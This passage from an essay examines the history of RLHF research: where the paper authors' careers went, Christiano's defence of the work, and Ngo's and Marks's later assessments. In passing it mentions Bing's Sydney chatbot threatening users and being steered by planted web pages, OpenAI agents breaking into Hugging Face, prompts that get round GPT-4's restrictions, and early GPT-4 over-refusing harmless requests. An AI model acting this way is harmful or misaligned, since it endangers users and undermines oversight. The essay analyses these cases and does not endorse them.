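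| Jan Leike | 2017 | Co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI | Co-leader of Alignment Science, Anthropic | Safety |
| Tom Brown | 2017 | Engineering lead for GPT-3, OpenAI | Co-founder, Anthropic | Leadership |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 | Research engineer, DeepMind | Senior research engineer and team lead, DeepMind | Not established |
| Shane Legg | 2017 | Co-founder, DeepMind (already in post) | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | Leadership |
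| Dario Amodei | 2017 | Co-founder, Anthropic | Chief executive, Anthropic | Leadership |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019 | Researcher, Redwood Research | Co-author of METR's study of AI progress (2025) | Safety |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2019 | Research on game theory | Research on agent foundations, UC Berkeley (2022) | Safety |
| Jeff Wu | 2019 | Alignment research, OpenAI | Research on the inner workings of models, OpenAI (2024) | Safety |
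| Alec Radford | 2019 | Language model research, OpenAI | Independent researcher; adviser to Thinking Machines Lab | Other |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | Language models and safety, DeepMind | Co-founder and chief scientist, Resolution | Safety |
| Long Ouyang | 2020 | Lead for GPT-4's instruction data, OpenAI | Same (2023) | Commercial |
| Ryan Lowe | 2020 | Co-leader of alignment for GPT-4, OpenAI | Full-stack alignment research programme | Safety |
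| Chelsea Voss | 2020 | Lead for running GPT-4's evaluations, OpenAI | Same (2023) | Commercial |
| Xu Jiang | 2022 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Diogo Almeida | 2022 | Data and evaluations for GPT-4, OpenAI | Chief executive, TypeSafe AI | Leadership |
| Carroll Wainwright | 2022 | Lead for GPT-4's instruction data infrastructure, OpenAI | AI adviser, Metaculus | Other |
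| Pamela Mishkin | 2022 | Lead for two sets of GPT-4 risk evaluations, OpenAI | Technical and policy work on safe models, OpenAI | Safety |
| Chong Zhang | 2022 | Co-leader of refusals and model safety for GPT-4, OpenAI | Same (2023) | Commercial |
| Sandhini Agarwal | 2022 | Launch safety lead for GPT-4, OpenAI | Researcher, OpenAI | Safety |
| Katarina Slama | 2022 | Model behaviour and post-training, OpenAI | Research scientist, UK AI Security Institute | Safety |
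| Alex Ray | 2022 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| John Schulman | 2022 | Leader of post-training, OpenAI | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines Lab | Leadership |
| Jacob Hilton | 2022 | Researcher, Alignment Research Center | Same | Safety |
| Fraser Kelton | 2022 | Head of product, OpenAI | Investor, Spark Capital | Other |
| Luke Miller | 2022 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
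| Maddie Simens | 2022 | Design lead for GPT-4, OpenAI | Same (2023) | Commercial |
| Amanda Askell | 2022 | Alignment research, Anthropic | Leader of work on Claude's character, Anthropic | Commercial |
| Peter Welinder | 2022 | Vice-president of product, OpenAI | Same | Commercial |

### The less visible careers

The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are the best record of what many of these people did next. They list 15 of the 29, usually with a specific job. Voss, who had worked full-time on the 2020 summaries for most of that project, led the running of GPT-4's evaluations. Voss also helped with the training data, monitored the training run and worked on the web version. Simens led the design. Jiang, Ray and Miller do not appear in the credits, so their latest confirmed work is the InstructGPT paper.

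Stiennon moved furthest from products. According to Future of Life Institute's *Nisan Stiennon*, he was a Google engineer on YouTube's recommendation system before he joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2018. In 2021 he turned to game theory and theoretical computer science, and then to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of rational agents, at Berkeley. He studies how agents cooperate, compete and bargain. This work is closer to the theory the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had wanted the field to do first than to anything in the human-feedback papers.

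Almeida now runs TypeSafe AI, a company built on a criticism of the method, which is developing systems to make decisions and do work without constant supervision. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Diogo Almeida*, he argues that RLHF rewards answers that satisfy an attentive person, which produces a good assistant but not necessarily a system that can be left unsupervised. He also thinks it can penalise visible doubt more than confident mistakes. Results from GPT-4 give some support for this. Before post-training, the model's confidence on a set of exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse afterwards. InstructGPT, however, hedged too much, apparently because of its labellers' instructions, so what developers ask labellers to reward seems to matter at least as much as the method. Almeida also has a commercial interest in criticising RLHF,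 because his company is developing an alternative.

Legg co-founded DeepMind seven years before the 2017 paper, so the paper did not launch his career. Martic stayed at DeepMind. An undated profile, me.sh's *Miljan Martic*, lists him as a senior research engineer and team lead without describing his team's work. He and Legg co-wrote Leike's 2018 paper on reward modelling, so it is reasonable to guess that Martic works on safety, though this is not established.

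The source for Slama's move to the British government is *Katarina Slama*, an entry in LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers. The directory is not always up to date, since it still lists Almeida at OpenAI.

### When one job serves both ends

Zhang co-led the work on refusals and model safety for GPT-4 and worked on its flagship training runs. After ordinary RLHF, the model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests, because the instructions to labellers had not covered every case. OpenAI's staff wrote rubrics that described good and bad refusals, and used GPT-4 to classify answers against them. These classifications became an extra reward during reinforcement learning, so the model scored well both for refusing to explain how to build a bomb and for answering requests that were allowed.

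An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one declined to endorse smoking but suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with all its safety measures in place, was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests, though people could still get round the restrictions with carefully designed prompts.

This was plainly safety work, and it also kept a product from being dangerous or irritating to customers. It did little to solve the problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot judge. In the count, Zhang falls under commercial training because the job was to train a model for sale, but someone who cares mostly about present-day misuse could fairly object.

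Agarwal and Mishkin are close to the same line. Agarwal was the launch safety lead for GPT-4 and one of two leaders of its system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's risks. Mishkin led the evaluations of the model's economic impact and of overreliance, which is when people trust a model more than they should. Mishkin describes an interest in making language models safe and fair, from both a technical and a policy perspective, on an undated personal page, *Pamela Fine Mishkin*. Both count as oversight because their main job was to assess risks, but they are less clear cases than an outside evaluator would be because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

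### Moving the doubtful cases

Under a strict recount, Agarwal and Mishkin move to the commercial category because they worked on product releases. Slama does too, because the well-documented part of Slama's career is at OpenAI.

A generous recount adds Zhang, Ouyang, Askell and Wainwright to the three still in safety. Ouyang described his own work as alignment, and Askell's work on character may prove important for controlling more capable models. LLMpeople calls Wainwright an AI safety researcher, although his confirmed role is at a forecasting site.

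| | Safety | Commercial | Leadership | Other | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Strict recount | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Generous recount | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Under the strict definition of safety work, 14 authors are in commercial work or company leadership and 8 are in safety. Under the generous definition, safety leads by 15 to 8. Whether most of the authors stayed in safety or left it depends heavily on the definition.

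More extreme definitions widen the range further. Excluding all safety research done inside AI companies would also remove Leike and Wu, leaving six. Accepting Amodei's view that Anthropic as a whole is a safety project would add him and Brown to the generous total, making 17. Each of the four people whose work is not established might or might not count.

### The earlier and later authors

The result varies much less between counts for the earlier authors. Of the 14 people on the papers from 2017 to 2020, seven are in safety on both the main count and the strict one, and eight on the generous one. Of the 15 people added in 2022, four are in safety on the main count, only Hilton on the strict one, and seven on the generous one.

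Some of this difference existed before anyone's career had time to change. The early papers came largely from people worried about safety, while the 2022 list also included product and policy staff. Ouyang and colleagues marked only four of the 15 newcomers as primary authors on the first page: Jiang, Almeida, Wainwright and Mishkin.

The gap on the main count is also small enough to be due to chance. Assigning the 11 safety careers at random among the 29 authors would give the earlier group seven or more about 18% of the time.

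A list of later jobs cannot separate the work's effect on people's careers from the interests that brought them to it. That would require comparing the authors with similar researchers who joined other projects at the same time. Christiano was writing about how to control AI two years before the first paper, and he would probably have continued even if its experiments had failed. The project may have made more difference to Ziegler, who left a doctorate to join the group.

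Some careers are also easier to trace than others. Safety researchers often explain their moves in public, and the press follows company founders, but an engineer or designer can change jobs without anybody writing about it. Three of the four people who could not be placed joined the list in 2022. The latest good evidence for Voss, Ouyang, Zhang and Simens is from March 2023, so it may be out of date. The count therefore probably misses some ordinary commercial jobs and may also miss people who have quietly moved into safety.

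The date of the count matters even for people who are easy to trace. Lowe is in the safety column now but would have been in the commercial one in 2022, when he led the work on InstructGPT. Schulman would have counted as a safety researcher during his few months at Anthropic.

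## How does Christiano defend the work, and does the defence hold?

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano published a retrospective defending his human-feedback research of 2017 to 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the work had helped to set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the two argued in the comments over the following weeks. Christiano's case for the work's value as research has held up fairly well. His case that it hardly sped up AI is weaker and depends on guesses about what would have happened without RLHF. Later events have most weakened his argument that holding the method back would have been dangerous.

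### The case for the research

Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge actions by their likely consequences and train systems to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm faster than anyone could react. But he did not know whether these problems would arise before or after AI had transformed society, and most of the remedies he could think of still involved learning from expensive human judgments.

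Christiano thought researchers should build the basic method first. Few people outside the field would care about a subtle flaw in human feedback if nobody had tried it, especially when existing models already failed in many ordinary ways. Building it would also let researchers test their predictions. For example, the 2020 summarisation experiments measured over-optimisation, which had been a general worry.

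Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, also defended doing plain RLHF before debate, in a 2026 comment on *What just happened?* He argued that if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the gains came from the debate or just from the human labels, which plain RLHF also uses. This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on what anyone else would have done.

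Christiano next argued that more ambitious methods use the same techniques. Debate and recursive reward modelling both need a reward learned from a judge whose time is expensive. That is true, but developing the techniques early only helps if the later methods are ready to use them. Christiano admitted in the comments that he had expected debate, and methods that break a task into smaller parts, to give interesting results on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. His estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100.

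Christiano considered this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. Safety researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop when it was needed, and spent those years on ideas that worked with smaller models. Irving's later experience makes the problem look worse, because in 2026 he still found that debates between models broke down after a few exchanges.

Christiano also valued the practical experience that the work gave researchers. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought this showed a lack of experience in getting things to work, because engineers can build complicated systems in small steps. He worried that a safety field that avoided any problem whose solution would make AI more useful would never learn to do engineering. The human-feedback projects taught people a lot, but commercial teams needed the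 same skills. His argument therefore supports training people, but it doesn't show that safety would get most of the benefit.

Christiano did not defend all work on RLHF. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it would help address an important failure, such as rare but disastrous mistakes or answers that people cannot check. The over-optimisation experiments and the book summaries meet that standard more easily than InstructGPT, which mostly fixed everyday faults, though Christiano thought some of those were worth fixing.

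Some critics rejected the whole approach, either because they thought RLHF would hide problems that developers ought to solve more deeply or because they thought nothing like it could work on very powerful AI. Christiano replied to the first objection that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He accepted that the second objection, if true, would make most of the benefits he claimed illusory. But he thought the existing arguments that such systems would learn to deceive people could justify a probability of 50%, not 90%.

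### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano wrote that someone was bound to develop RLHF eventually, all the more so as it became more useful. He thought safety researchers generally cause only a small part of AI progress, because there are few of them and they are not trying to speed it up.

One commenter argued that if others would have done the same work, it achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, it was responsible for the commercial consequences. Christiano answered that doing inevitable work earlier still has real effects, as it does in most of science. But the same reasoning applies to the harm. A reader of *What just happened?* complained in 2026 that people who argue for speeding AI up tend to credit the work with the good effects and assume the bad ones would have happened anyway.

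One version of Christiano's position avoids this double standard. Suppose safety researchers developed RLHF years early, and companies would have adopted it only when it became profitable, whoever had invented it. The early work would then have brought forward the research but not the products. Christiano seems to have meant something like this when he said that his group did this work before it was a big deal commercially.

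OpenAI's papers make such a clean separation unlikely. Four months after the summarisation paper, the company deployed its first instruction-following models, which members of the same group had trained. Christiano's own account creates another difficulty, because he had justified the early work partly by saying that most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgments. If that belief was widespread, companies might have taken longer to try it on their own.

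As evidence, Habryka said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had independently set up an RLHF operation between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The one exception he gave was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He gave that interval as a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind had trained Sparrow by then, but Irving had led that project after leaving OpenAI.

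Christiano's best example was Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka wasn't convinced. Schulman also cared about safety, he argued, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's later career in commercial post-training fits Christiano's description better than Habryka's.

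There is better evidence for Christiano that neither of them mentioned. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects by other researchers, some published between 2016 and 2019, that had used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue, story generation and several other language tasks. Those projects were much smaller, and none led to a product like ChatGPT, but they show that the basic idea was not confined to one group of safety researchers. It is hard to believe that companies would never have found it. No available evidence shows whether they would have needed six more months or three more years.

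### Would imitation have worked nearly as well?

Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

That omits several differences. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a more capable model. Christiano added that it was the first of these models OpenAI had trained to talk directly to ordinary users, that it was easy to try, and that few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Other readers disagreed about how much the interface mattered. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, and found its conversation unimpressive,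 whereas ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the first day.

Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which he said showed a real but modest improvement. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI warned that its models might also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, in the form of labellers' ratings.

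People in the debate used "RLHF" both for reinforcement learning against a reward model and for any training on human ratings, and this caused mistakes on both sides. For example, critics blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers described in a well-known LessWrong post, but the model in that post, text-davinci-002, was trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning. Christiano's claim that companies could have managed without RLHF is plausible if the term means only the reinforcement learning, but much less plausible if it includes all training on human ratings.

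The InstructGPT experiments were better controlled, but they are easy to misread. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues against Christiano that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a supervised model more than 100 times its size. The larger model was actually plain GPT-3. Ngo's mistake seems to come from the first chart in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which shows how often labellers preferred each model to a supervised model with 175 billion parameters. The team used that model as a common baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. The result Ngo cites is a separate comparison between the small InstructGPT model and GPT-3, which both appear on the chart.

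Ngo needed the comparison between models of equal size, in which labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time. This substantial difference counts against "nearly as well", at least with the roughly 13,000 example answers that OpenAI had. The supervised model even had some help from learning from human feedback, because the team used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

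In a footnote to the essay, Ngo reports Barnes's objection that the small model's result was probably inflated, because OpenAI had trained it to please labellers and then asked labellers to judge it. When a reader asked about this in the comments, Ngo conceded that it might greatly reduce the factor of 100. Ouyang and colleagues had tested for part of this problem. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. So the models had not learned much that was specific to individual labellers, though they could still have learned tastes that the labellers shared with each other but not with customers.

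The same experiments show that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. The team also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse on customers' requests than the one trained on about 13,000 examples, most of which resembled those requests. A company with better examples might therefore have needed reinforcement learning less than OpenAI did.

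Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility in *LIMA*, four months after Christiano's retrospective. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. This supports Christiano, but the models differed in much more than their post-training. The researchers also found their model less robust than commercial products.

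Later work made reinforcement learning look more useful. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that many of them had preferred supervised training at first but found reinforcement learning highly effective for the time and money it took. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on the same underlying models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF models generalised better to requests unlike those in training, but gave less varied answers.

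Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers, and several commenters expected RLHF to improve those more than ordinary ones. Habryka thought the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023 was an example. It sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had used the next best alternative to RLHF. If so, he argued, a chatbot could succeed as a product with RLHF but not with that alternative.

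But this was only a guess about Sydney's training, even though *What just happened?* later presented it as fact. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages there to influence it. One commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot, neither trained with RLHF, did not. Sydney shows that a careless launch can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about what good supervised training would have achieved.

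Schulman answered a similar question in his 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. According to a machine-written summary by the note-taking service TwinMind, he thought outsiders could have come close to ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning alone if OpenAI had let them fine-tune GPT-3.5. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. People would have had to repeatedly edit the model's own outputs and train it on the corrected versions. This would have avoided reinforcement learning, but it goes well beyond simple imitation and keeps Christiano's central idea from 2015 that people should respond to what the system itself produces.

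### How many weeks did it cost?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of additional investment, with at least half of the effect due to RLHF. Christiano thought this was far too high. He argued that if every product and decision that people call crucial deserved that much credit, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. He later pointed out a flaw in his own argument. Independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would produce a typical swing of only $100 billion (√100 × 10).

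The two had also been thinking of different totals for AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 figure at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large technology companies spent internally. On that definition, $10 billion is 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner extra spending would bring powerful AI. If AI progress rose in proportion to spending, 2% to 5% more money for a year would bring it forward by 1 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano's guesses were close to that, and Habryka's were several times higher.

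| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Accepted 2% to 5% | $10 billion, which is 2% to 5% |
| Effect of that money | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than 1 if it lasted only a year | 3 to 5 times that of ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI |
| Other effects | Some further acceleration, mainly from more people entering the field | Further investment, and a small chance of a much worse race |
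| Total effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, so this one assumption accounts for much of the gap. Habryka admitted that he was very unsure of it. The result also depends on the total that the $10 billion is compared with. Another commenter doubted that the major companies could use more than about $50 billion in 2023. With that total, $10 billion is 20%, and the same simple proportion gives about ten weeks.

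Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, people would have realised how good language models were when GPT-4 was released, if not before. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought forward the rush of attention by at most 15 weeks, and AI progress probably by less, because companies need time to turn money into chips and staff. But GPT-4 might have attracted less attention if ChatGPT had not already shown millions of people how to use such a model. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

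Long after publishing the retrospective, Christiano added a footnote about his own responsibility. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is not directly comparable, because it is for the release of a product that many people built after Christiano had left OpenAI.

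He added that even a week would not be a major loss, because so few people in 2018 were doing anything to reduce the risk. How much that week mattered depends on what those people would have done with it. In the 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter argued that companies will work on obvious dangers whenever they appear, as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such a danger appears sooner, companies get no more time to react to it, and researchers have less time to work on less obvious problems, which companies have little reason to pay for.

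These estimates are still hard to check. Ngo reports that AI investment accounted for 39% of America's real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the boom was larger than the one Christiano and Habryka were discussing. But nobody can observe how those years would have gone without ChatGPT. A boom this large could mean that ChatGPT's release had enormous effects, or that so much money was coming anyway that the release date hardly mattered.

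### Would delay have been more dangerous?

Christiano thought that even if RLHF did speed up AI, holding it back would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential for progress. In his view, people would have kept underestimating language models, so progress would have been slower for a time, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

Christiano made the same argument about money. He preferred that the training run for the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies already spending heavily would have less room to speed up. He also believed that most useful safety work would come late, when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. For these reasons he thought the later rush would cancel out most of the benefit of going slower, though he did not say all of it.

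Suppose AI becomes able to do AI research when the world has 10 million suitable chips, rather than several years later when it has 40 million. With fewer chips, developers can run fewer artificial researchers and fewer experiments at once, so each further advance takes longer. The dangerous period begins sooner but lasts longer, which gives people more time to respond while they can see what they are dealing with.

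*What just happened?* disputes this reasoning. Ngo says the obvious starting assumption is that doing something earlier lets people do more later. He also complains that safety researchers have used overhangs to defend speeding up investment, algorithms and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would hold back progress later. The main remaining limit was the supply of chips, but AI products have made chips and data centres so profitable that companies are investing heavily in more of them.

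Ngo's other objection concerns AI that speeds up its own development through better software. If AI systems can quickly improve their algorithms on existing chips, a shortage of new chips will not slow the most dangerous period much. Work that people justified as a way to use up spare hardware would then only have brought that period closer. Ngo does not expect software alone to produce such explosive progress, but he argues that many safety researchers now take the possibility seriously, and that it conflicts with their earlier argument.

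One defender of the overhang argument replied in the comments that Ngo had misunderstood it. The defender said everyone accepted that early progress would bring powerful AI sooner, and the argument was only that the last stages would then go more slowly. That would still hold for a software-driven intelligence explosion, the defender argued, because it would run on fewer chips. Another commenter accepted the logic but thought the timing had turned out almost as badly as possible, because AI seemed likely to start improving itself in the next two or three years, just as companies were adding chips fastest.

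The argument therefore depends on which moved forward more, the date at which AI can improve itself or the supply of chips. If ChatGPT brought the date forward by a month and did nothing else, the dangerous period would start with slightly fewer chips. But it also led companies to buy many more chips, which could easily outweigh a month's difference. The defender acknowledged that this could undermine the argument and had not worked out the details. Marks, who agreed with most of Christiano's case for the research, called the arguments about overhangs "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

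Christiano's forecasts have changed in a way that makes the argument harder to sustain. In October 2023, the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* described his timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, he expected that once AI could do all AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. If he is right, using up some potential early has not prevented a very abrupt final stage. A delay might have made that stage even more abrupt, but no one can observe that.

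Christiano's belief that safety work would be most productive when AI systems were close to being dangerous has held up better, because researchers can now study real agents that misbehave. But this doesn't mean that anyone should hurry to reach that point, and one reader asked in 2023 whether it wouldn't be better for everyone to agree to stop rushing.

### The objection he took more seriously

Christiano thought critics who blamed RLHF were focusing on the wrong thing. In the comments, he wrote that the main argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. He did not accept that this help had made things worse overall, but he found that disagreement more interesting.

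Habryka's guesses support this ranking, since he thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Amodei and Brown, who had worked on the first human-feedback paper, were central to building GPT-3, and Radford had led the work on GPT-2. Their part in the larger models is well documented and doesn't depend on how much reinforcement learning added to a chatbot.

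The two objections are hard to separate, however, because Amodei had wanted a stronger language model partly so that people could discuss human values with it while giving feedback. So even if a company could have built something like ChatGPT without RLHF, the hope of aligning AI through human feedback was already a safety reason for OpenAI to train the larger models that ChatGPT needed.

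## How do others from the same circle judge the work now?

Ngo's August 2026 history of the field, *What just happened?*, centres on the objection that Christiano had taken more seriously. It argues that safety researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AGI while calling much of that work alignment. Others who did the work or inherited it disagree about how it turned out. Marks thinks the early research was sound and that Ngo has not counted its benefits. Leike believes alignment looks increasingly solvable, while Irving and Christiano want AI companies to slow down now. The methods meant to come after human feedback exist, but nobody has shown that they would work on AI much more capable than people.

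### Ngo's case against the work

Ngo finds very little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done differently. Christiano's theoretical case for amplification relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but the papers on language models added reinforcement learning because it performed better. Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, whose first author was Askell, set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that the company had no such assistant to align and had to invent one first, and he finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly.

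In the comments, Ngo broke the reasoning down into steps. Christiano's early theory dealt with the hard part of the problem. He then justified the human-feedback experiments as a way to make more of that work possible, and Amodei justified larger models as a way to improve the experiments. Each step sounds reasonable, but the experiments and larger models only help with alignment if somebody goes back to the hard part. Ngo thinks people came to treat the supporting work as alignment itself.

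Ngo blames the habit of judging work by its marginal impact, the difference one more person's effort makes. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can usually find one in which the job they already want does some good. He compares this to an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. That plan depends on what other investors do, and many of them have the same plan.

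Ngo includes himself in this. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post criticising the field for tolerating AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would help safety by reducing an overhang of computing power. He took this at face value until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have added computing power.

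Ngo argues that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do that calculation. One of the people he judges is Irving, whose nonprofit, Resolution, offered Ngo a research job and then withdrew it out of concern that his published political opinions would make it harder to hire others.

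Ngo's account of what people did is more convincing than his account of why, though he partly revised even the first. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who thought Christiano's plans would fail, had praised the 2020 summarisation paper when it came out. Yudkowsky replied that he was happy the team had realised its method would break under too much optimisation pressure and had measured how much it could take, which he called unprecedented at the time. The exchange moved Ngo somewhat towards the view that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

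Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. According to a commenter, Amodei said in an interview that the company held the chatbot back for fear of accelerating the race. A company that cared only about winning would have released it. Ngo completely withdrew another charge, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

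Part of his evidence for insincerity is that people had defended language models as safer than reinforcement learning, and then safety researchers at all three companies added reinforcement learning to language models. But someone could honestly fear DeepMind's agents, which were meant to learn almost everything by trial and error, and still accept early RLHF, which made fairly small changes to a model that had already learned from human writing. The distinction matters less now that companies use far more reinforcement learning.

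Ngo also argues that, because Christiano did not criticise OpenAI in public, people took his thoughtfulness as a sign that the company's strategy was sound. That is a real harm, but public silence is poor evidence of what someone believed. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled in the comments that the company used to guide researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument. At OpenAI, people disagreed in private. A researcher from its reinforcement learning team remembered telling everyone involved in WebGPT that the argument about honesty was not a good reason to do the project.

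### Marks's reply

Marks agreed in the comments on *What just happened?* that he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. He therefore accepted that he should change his own work at Anthropic if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had.

Marks argued that alignment research will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A method that solved the deeper problems would probably fix some of the everyday ones too. So Ngo has to weigh the work's benefits as well as show that it sped up AI, and Marks thought Ngo had assumed those benefits were close to zero.

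Marks named three things that could have gone worse. Current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, partly because they refrain from it and partly because of safeguards. They write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. They are useful for work that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating how another AI system has behaved. He thought all three probably owed a lot to the decision to build AI from language models.

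Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but attributed most of them to luck. Marks's argument may also have the same double standard that readers had found in Christiano's, because if safety researchers deserve credit for steering AI towards language models, they also share responsibility for how soon companies built powerful ones.

Another commenter asked how Ngo could call the work discrediting without estimating how much harm it did. Ngo answered that such estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise, so people can bend them to suit themselves. He wanted the field to treat such arguments as rationalisation unless the person making them had shown real integrity, for instance by being willing to call out a boss's harmful research. The commenter thought this would rule out too many good projects, and preferred that people make honest estimates even though some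 would fool themselves.

It is easier to assess whether the group advanced alignment faster than capabilities, as many of its members said they were trying to do. One commenter thought it plausible that they had failed at this, even if their work was good overall. He argued that if people worried about safety had refused all capabilities work, most of Anthropic's staff might now be working on alignment. He estimated that 90% were working on capabilities instead. The person he was debating believed that without any safety community, alignment would be further behind at today's level of capability. Both could be right, because the first was comparing the community with a more careful version of itself, and the second with no community.

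One of the researchers on the paper *Safetywashing* reported in the thread that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. These included benchmarks for alignment with human preferences, the target of RLHF. A company can therefore improve its score on such a test just by training a more capable model.

Marks compared his position to that of an engineer who improves the aim of weapons during a war, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that the army will also fight better. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it. He imagined that people trying to prevent the war had developed the targeting systems, and that the results were so impressive that they attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in military investment. By then, he argued, nobody could tell who in the movement was still trying to prevent the war.

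Marks checks his motives by asking whether he would be happy for every AI company to have his results. He admitted publishing less than he used to. Some of the work he doesn't publish is routine or involves company secrets, and some makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Commercial pressure therefore affects how much Anthropic's safety research helps people outside the company.

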